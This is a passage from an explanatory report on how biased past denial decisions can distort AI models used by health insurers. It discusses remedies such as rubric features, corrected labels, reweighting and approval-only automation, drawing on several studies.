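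The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. One of the Commission's examples is a system that assesses applications for care and determines whether an outside body should examine them in depth, which is high-risk even if an employee decides to forward the case. A public insurer's model might therefore need documented labels even if a private insurer's nearly identical model does not. The Commission's guidelines on these categories were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so what counts as high-risk could change.

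### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies often object that outside scrutiny would expose trade secrets, as Idaho's Medicaid program did before a court made it disclose its budget formula. The NAIC's draft deals with this by keeping insurers' answers confidential, as far as each state's law allows. Regulators could then examine a model's training data, but patients and researchers could not. Patients suing insurers over AI-assisted denials have complained about this lack of transparency, including about the tools' training data.

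Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold records of where labels came from than to withhold the model. An auditor does not need the model's code to find out who denied a request, which policy they applied and how any appeal ended. An insurer might reasonably want to protect its internal criteria or its contract with a vendor, but it could still publish aggregate figures, such as the share of training labels that came from each contractor or the share later reversed on appeal.

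Privacy is a more serious concern, because clinicians can't re-review a denial without the patient's medical records. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers insurers, providers and the clearinghouses that process their data, but not every technology company that obtains it. Some states, including Maryland, also bar insurers' reviewers from using patient data beyond its intended purpose. An insurer can reduce the risk by having outside clinicians work within its systems and by replacing reviewers' names with codes, which still lets the auditor compare reviewers.

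Checking for racial bias requires data on patients' race, which is especially sensitive and which insurers often lack, as Anterior's fairness test showed. The EU's July 2026 amendment added a legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to A&O Shearman (2026). This makes an audit easier to justify legally, but an insurer that has never collected the data would still have to ask patients for it or estimate it, with some error, from details such as names and addresses.

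## Can biased labels be corrected or worked around?

An insurer that finds biased labels in its archive of past decisions can keep them but limit the facts its model uses, so that the model is less likely to learn the bias. It can also replace or adjust the labels. Both approaches have worked in experiments, mostly outside insurance, but they rest on assumptions that the insurer cannot confirm from the archive alone.

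### An admissions test with a known bias

Researchers need to know how biased the labels are to test whether a remedy works, but they rarely know this. Isley and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the bias themselves, using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The team treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of *b* points, trying values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

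Each application contained a resume, transcripts, essays and letters of recommendation. The team used a general-purpose text model to turn these documents into about 1,000 numbers per applicant, called an embedding, and trained a regression on the embeddings to predict the altered scores. They left out gender, but a separate model could still use the embeddings to tell men's applications from women's, with an AUC of 99.6%.

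To measure how much bias the regression had inherited, the team made a male and a female version of every application. They changed names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership in a sorority, and compared the average predicted scores of the two versions. They proved that the gap follows a simple formula if the added bias depends only on the applicant's gender:

inherited bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × *g*

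The injected advantage is 2*b*, because men gain *b* points and women lose *b*. The factor *g* is the average rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the female version is swapped for the male one, so it measures how much the embedding reveals about gender. It ranges from 0, when the embedding reveals nothing about gender and none of the added bias gets through, to 1, when it reveals gender completely and all of the bias gets through.

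In this experiment *g* was 0.91, and the baseline was −0.64, a slight bias against men. With *b* = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in favor of men. The measured bias broadly followed the formula. With a different text model, *g* was 0.67, so the added bias had less effect on the measured bias.

The team also simulated a program that admits the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell, almost to zero when *b* was 2.5. The admitted class had lower original scores because less qualified men had displaced better qualified women.

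The baseline bias is surprising because it appears even when the model learns from the original scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embedding misses some qualities that officers value and that women more often have, perhaps including experience in public service, so the model uses signs of gender as a substitute. The same problem might explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down resumes containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring records.

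### Why hiding the group falls short

An obvious remedy is to redact signs of gender before the model reads the text. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", but a model could still identify applicants' gender with an AUC of 81.3% from subtler patterns in the writing. A model that reads redacted applications passes the swap test automatically, because the male and female versions are identical. Passing therefore proves little, since the model can still favor real men over real women.

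Orthogonalization removes whatever is correlated with gender from the embedding instead of from the text. If it succeeds completely, women's share of the admitted class equals their share of applicants, whatever their qualifications. This penalizes women if they are the stronger applicants on average. In the experiment, orthogonalized models kept a moderate bias and admitted a weaker class than the best method did.

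Marginalization means scoring a male and a female version of every application and averaging the results. This removes any difference between the versions, including the baseline bias against men. But the officers' original scores showed no significant gender gap once the team accounted for qualifications, so the baseline bias seems to have come from missing information rather than unfair scoring. Removing it lowered women's scores for no good reason, so the model admitted fewer women.

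### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues got better results by choosing which information to include instead of which to remove. They worked with the program's admissions staff to list 396 measures that officers considered relevant: 335 from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from resumes. A language model filled in the measures for each applicant, and the regression used them in place of the embedding.

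These rubric features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 61.7%. The models built on them had almost no bias in the swap test at any value of *b*. They also admitted the most gender-balanced classes and those with the highest original scores. Even a random tenth of the features kept the bias near zero, although class quality improved as the team added more features.

An ordinary accuracy check would have wrongly favored the embedding models because they matched the altered scores more closely, even though the rubric models were closer to the original scores.

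The method failed when the team attached the bias to something in the rubric. They added an advantage for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still passed the swap test and admitted more women than the embedding model did, but it learned to overvalue those majors. As the advantage grew, the original scores of the applicants it admitted fell below those of the applicants the embedding model admitted.

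### Why fewer features can help

The success of the rubric fits an earlier theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, which shows when leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome. In their main example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Offenses there more often lead to arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, this person is also less likely to offend again. A model trained on arrests still gives this person the higher score, because police are more likely to arrest them. Without neighborhood data, the model would rate the two people equally, which is closer to the truth.

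Something similar could happen with insurance contractors. Suppose two clinics have the same past denial rate, but a strict contractor reviews one clinic's requests and a lenient contractor reviews the other's. The clinic with the strict contractor has probably sent fewer unjustified requests. If the insurer gives the model the contractor's name, the model will predict more denials for that clinic, and an insurer that reads the prediction as a measure of need will wrongly conclude that the clinic's patients have less need for the care requested.

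Adding features helps when label errors are random and unrelated to the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show how much the decision to include a feature can depend on an assumption. They used records of 25,918 felony arrests and simulated actual offending, which nobody can observe. Leaving out the arrest location improved the model when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Keeping the location was better when they assumed a strong enough effect in the other direction.

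Some researchers recommend collecting the true label for a small group of cases, even if the group is too small to train a model. An insurer could have a few hundred requests independently re-reviewed and use the results to compare models with and without a doubtful feature.

### Would a rubric work for coverage requests?

Insurers can base a rubric on their coverage policies, which are already lists of criteria. A rubric for nursing-facility stays might record how far the patient can walk, whether she needs daily skilled therapy and whether anyone can help at home.

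The formula suggests how much this could achieve. In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly denied 10% of qualifying requests in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose a model can tell which requests qualify. If its features also fully reveal the group, its predicted denial rates for qualifying requests will differ by the full 30 points. If the features make requests from B look only 20 points more likely to belong to B than requests from A do, the gap shrinks to 0.30 × 20, or 6 points.

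The admissions result carries over only if the rubric covers everything that legitimately affects the decision. Otherwise, the model may use signs of group membership to fill the gaps, as the embedding models apparently did. The software that fills in the rubric must also read every hospital's records equally well. If one hospital writes shorter notes, its patients could appear to meet fewer criteria. Finally, the criteria must not reveal the group, which may be hard to ensure for nursing home residents, whose disabilities could identify them.

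The hardest condition to meet is that the past bias must not involve a criterion in the rubric. If reviewers were too strict about long-term care hospitals, a rubric cannot hide that bias from a model, because the model has to know which service the doctor requested. This resembles the experiment with college majors. A rubric based on the insurer's own rules could also carry over restrictions such as the x-ray requirement for MRIs. Clinicians working from Medicare's criteria would be more likely to leave these out.

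Isley and colleagues tested only one master's program. They expect similar results wherever experts can state their criteria clearly, but their study did not cover medical decisions. Even a perfect rubric would not show how many past denials were wrong. The insurer has to change the labels to correct those errors.

### Replacing the denials

In the care-management study, a better label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group without any change in the inputs. An insurer has three main candidates to replace its first decisions:

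| New label | Assumption | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result after appeal | Appeals reverse the wrong denials, and denials that nobody appealed were right | Very low, because the insurer has the results | Most wrong denials keep their labels |
| Independent re-review | Outside clinicians can judge need from the file | High, because clinicians have to read each case | The file lacks evidence, or the clinicians share the insurer's assumptions |
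| Later health outcome | The patient's later health shows whether the service was necessary | Months of follow-up and data from other providers | Nobody sees how the patient would have done under the other decision |

Appeal results are the easiest correction to add, and an insurer has little reason to leave a reversed denial labeled as a denial in its training data. But insurers reversed only about a fifth of the denials that the inspector general faulted in 2019, so the other four-fifths would have kept the wrong label.

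Using appeals to correct labels can also create a new bias. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 requests from each of two hospitals. The first hospital appeals 40 of these denials and the second appeals 5, and all the appeals succeed. After the insurer updates the labels, 60 wrong denials remain for the first hospital and 95 for the second. Dropping all unappealed denials would not help much either, because the only denials left would be those the insurer upheld on appeal.

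Independent re-review comes closest to measuring medical need, but it takes a lot of work. In the earlier study of patients whose hearts had stopped, experts made at least 4,287 separate judgments, an effort Shen and colleagues do not expect every hospital to repeat. The experts rated the chance of recovery on a seven-level scale, from none to more likely than not. An insurer could have its reviewers use a similar scale, so that a request that would split them four to three is not recorded as a certain denial.

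A small re-reviewed sample can still improve estimates from a large archive. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts people's gender from their names. The model rarely classified men as women, but it classified 32.8% of women as men, which distorted an estimate of the gender wage gap. Using only people whose gender was known removed the distortion but left a small, noisy sample. The paper recommends combining the two, using the known cases to correct the distortion and the full dataset to keep the estimate precise.

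An insurer could correct its model's estimate for each service by having clinicians re-review a sample of requests. Suppose the model estimates that 25% of nursing-facility requests are unjustified. Clinicians re-review 400 of these requests, chosen at random, and their judgments average 15 percentage points lower than the model's scores for the same cases. The corrected estimate is 10%. This fixes the average for the service, but individual scores could still be wrong if past reviewers treated some patients or hospitals worse than others.

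Using patients' later health outcomes as labels avoids relying on professional judgment, as using patients' own reports of pain did in the study of knee X-rays. But these outcomes don't show how a denied patient would have done with the service. Patients who have trouble seeing a doctor may also have few recorded complications, so treating a lack of recorded complications as proof that a denial was right would repeat the mistake of using cost to measure illness.

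### Correcting for an assumed error rate

If re-reviewing enough cases is too expensive, the insurer can estimate how often its reviewers made mistakes and correct for them mathematically. Suppose that reviewers never approve an unjustified request and that they wrongly deny a share *w* of qualifying ones. Then

share approved = (1 − *w*) × share that qualify

To find the share of requests that qualify, the insurer divides the share approved by 1 − *w*, where *w* is the share of qualifying requests that reviewers wrongly denied. In group B, reviewers approved 48% of requests and wrongly denied 40% of the qualifying ones, so 80% of requests qualified (0.48 / 0.60). Fogliato and colleagues use the same relation for people who reoffend without being caught.

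The insurer does not know that *w* is 40%, however. The table shows the effect of different guesses, both for the whole group and for one request that the model gives a 36% chance of approval:

| Assumed *w* | Estimated share of B that qualifies | Estimated chance that this request qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 69% | 51% |
| 40% (correct) | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 96% | 72% |

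An insurer that approves requests that are more likely than not to qualify would approve this one if it assumed a value of 30% and deny it if it assumed 20%. The archive is little help in choosing between these guesses. It rules out only values above 52%, which would require more than 100% of requests to qualify.

Correcting labels with an average error rate for all services can leave the worst errors almost unchanged. In the rough Medicare Advantage figures given earlier, insurers denied 7.4% of requests, and 13% of those denials were wrong. If every approval was correct, insurers wrongly denied about 1% of qualifying requests. Applying that 1% to group B would raise its estimated qualifying share only from 48.0% to 48.5%.

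Small mistakes about *w* also matter when denials are rare. With the 7.4% denial rate, assuming *w* is 1% implies that 6.5% of requests are unjustified, while assuming 2% implies 5.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in estimates of how often people see rule-breaking content online. Its correction is exact if the error rates are known, but wrong if, for example, errors are more common among high-risk items and the rates come from a sample that does not reflect this.

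Which cases are mislabeled can matter more than how many. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tested this on job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. An estimate based on those labels was 0.086, when the true value was 0.150. About two-thirds of the error came from which remote jobs the model had missed, and a third from how many it had missed. A researcher who used the classical correction would have concluded the labels were safe.

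### Training with corrected labels

The same correction can be made while a model is being trained. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses separate error rates for each group to adjust the penalty for each prediction so that, on average, it equals the penalty under correct labels. For group B, with *w* at 40%, each recorded approval would count as 1.67 approvals minus 0.67 denials. This would change the totals from 48 approvals and 52 denials to 80 and 20, which are the true numbers.

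The method assumes that errors are random among cases in the same group with the same true answer, so it can fail if a company rule caused most of one hospital's wrong denials.

Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels in several standard datasets and required each model to have similar error rates across groups. In an income dataset, a model trained on the corrupted labels without correction was 76.1% accurate, and its true error rates differed between men and women by up to 8.4 percentage points. Correcting for the corruption using its known rates raised accuracy to 81.2% and cut the gap to 1.5 points. When the team estimated the rates from the data instead, the gap was still small, but accuracy was no better than without the correction.

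The correction can also do harm. In a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, the gap rose from 2.7 to 11.8 points, even when the correction used the true rates. Applying it to the income data with uncorrupted labels lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%. An insurer that overestimated its reviewers' mistakes could similarly damage labels that were mostly right.

Requiring equal results across groups without correcting the labels is also risky. Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the women's labels in the income data, then trained a model to identify high or low earners equally well among men and women. The requirement lowered accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%, even though every man's label was correct.

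An insurer unsure of its error rates can report results for a range of plausible rates instead of one corrected figure. This is more honest, but the range still depends on what the insurer considers plausible. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that such an analysis can be "dangerously misleading" if it includes unrealistic assumptions.

### Reweighting the archive

Reweighting changes how much each case counts in training without changing its label. A common version gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated. In the A and B example, 40% of all requests end in denial. Approvals in B get a weight of 0.60 / 0.48 = 1.25, and denials in B get 0.40 / 0.52 = 0.77. After similar adjustments in A, both groups have a weighted denial rate of 40%.

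Reweighting takes almost no extra work and removes the gap between the groups, which is right in this example because they have the same need. It does not produce the correct denial rate, since only 20% of requests in each group are unjustified. If group B really had sent more unjustified requests, reweighting would hide that difference.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in simulated data with accurate labels. In one version, a minority group made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition being predicted, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting made the groups' rates of missed cases more similar, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority group, about 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only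 accuracy would not have noticed.

Ionescu and colleagues add that reweighting may partly correct the bias if a group's cases are missing from the records because its members had less access to care. The choice therefore depends on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real, and an insurer would have to re-review cases to find out.

### Adjusting spending before fitting a payment formula

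Governments face a related problem when they decide how much to pay insurers. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with expensive conditions, using a formula fitted to past spending. *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can preserve rationing. In its extreme example, insurers restrict cancer care so severely that patients receive only $1,000 of it. A formula fitted to that spending would set low payments for cancer patients, so insurers would still have a reason to avoid them.

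Their remedy is to change the spending data before fitting the formula, so that the data reflect what policymakers think the system should spend. *A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models in Health care* calls this target normative spending. Bergquist and colleagues tested the idea on 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare. They raised recorded spending by 10% for everyone with a mental illness, kept total payments the same, and refitted the formula. They also tried two other remedies. The table shows average payment minus average cost per person, so a negative number means that a plan would lose money on the group:

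| Method | Mental illness and another major chronic condition | Mental illness only | Heart disease only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −$1,026 | $415 | −$101 |
| Raise recorded spending by 10% | −$257 | $748 | −$214 |
| Add more mental health diagnoses | −$789 | $623 | −$170 |
| Force the same average payment for mental illness as the 10% increase | −$468 | $1,021 | −$247 |

Raising recorded spending helped the group with the largest shortfall the most, and the formula predicted individual spending almost as well as before. But the change also increased the overpayment for people with only a mental illness and the underpayment for people with only heart disease.

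A second test shows that correcting the labels helps a group only to the extent that the inputs identify it. People in lower-income zip codes received $162 less care per year than others, relative to what their health would predict. Raising their recorded spending by 10% increased the average payment for them by only $25, because the formula had no feature that identified them. Adding such a feature without raising the recorded spending cut the payment by $127, because the formula could then reproduce their low spending more accurately. Doing both raised the payment by $867, although the reported averages imply that total payments also rose by about 6%.

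The method assumes that insurers will spend more on people when they receive more money for them. It is easy to run, but policymakers have to decide how much spending is right, and Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers often do not know this. The 10% used in these tests was arbitrary. The approach would break the cycle more directly in a country such as the Netherlands, which fits its formula to the spending of the insurers it pays. Medicare fits its formula to data from traditional Medicare, so a private plan's denials do not enter the formula directly.

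### Automating only approvals

An insurer can also keep its biased labels and limit what the model is allowed to decide. The simplest safeguard is to let the model approve requests but not deny them, as several insurers and vendors say they already do.

This safeguard is limited because the remaining requests go back to the reviewers whose decisions trained the model. In the earlier example with a 90% approval threshold, wrongful denials disappeared in A, but reviewers in B kept wrongly denying 40% of qualifying requests. The safeguard depends on those reviewers being reasonably accurate, or at least not getting stricter once the model is in place.

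Before automation, reviewers in the example denied 80 of every 200 requests, or 40%. After the model approves the 80 qualifying requests from A, reviewers see the other 120 and deny 72 of them, or 60%. Reviewers who know that the model has already approved the strongest requests may start to expect to find a reason to deny the rest. The example assumes that they don't, and no published study of insurers appears to have tested whether they do.

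The insurer could combine the safeguard with a noise correction. Qualifying requests in B have a 60% predicted chance of approval, and dividing that figure by 1 − *w* would raise it to 100% if the insurer knew the true error rate. To pass the 90% threshold, the insurer would have to assume that reviewers wrongly denied at least a third of B's qualifying requests. If it assumed 30%, the corrected figure would be 86%, and it would send all of these requests back to the reviewers.

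Automatic approvals also distort the data used to train later models. If the insurer includes them as labels, all of A's qualifying requests will appear as approved, and the recorded gap with B will grow from 30 percentage points to 40. If it leaves them out, the only requests left from A will be unjustified ones that were denied. To avoid both problems, the insurer could send a random share of the requests it would have approved automatically to human review and give those cases more weight in training. Some of those patients would have to wait longer, and a few might be wrongly denied, unless the insurer approved their requests at once and used the review only to create a label.

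Changing who reviews the remaining requests would address the limit directly. If the insurer required two reviewers to agree before denying a request, and each independently made the wrong decision in 40% of B's qualifying cases, the share of those cases wrongly denied would fall to 16%. If both reviewers followed the same company rule, they would make the same mistakes, and the share would stay at 40%.
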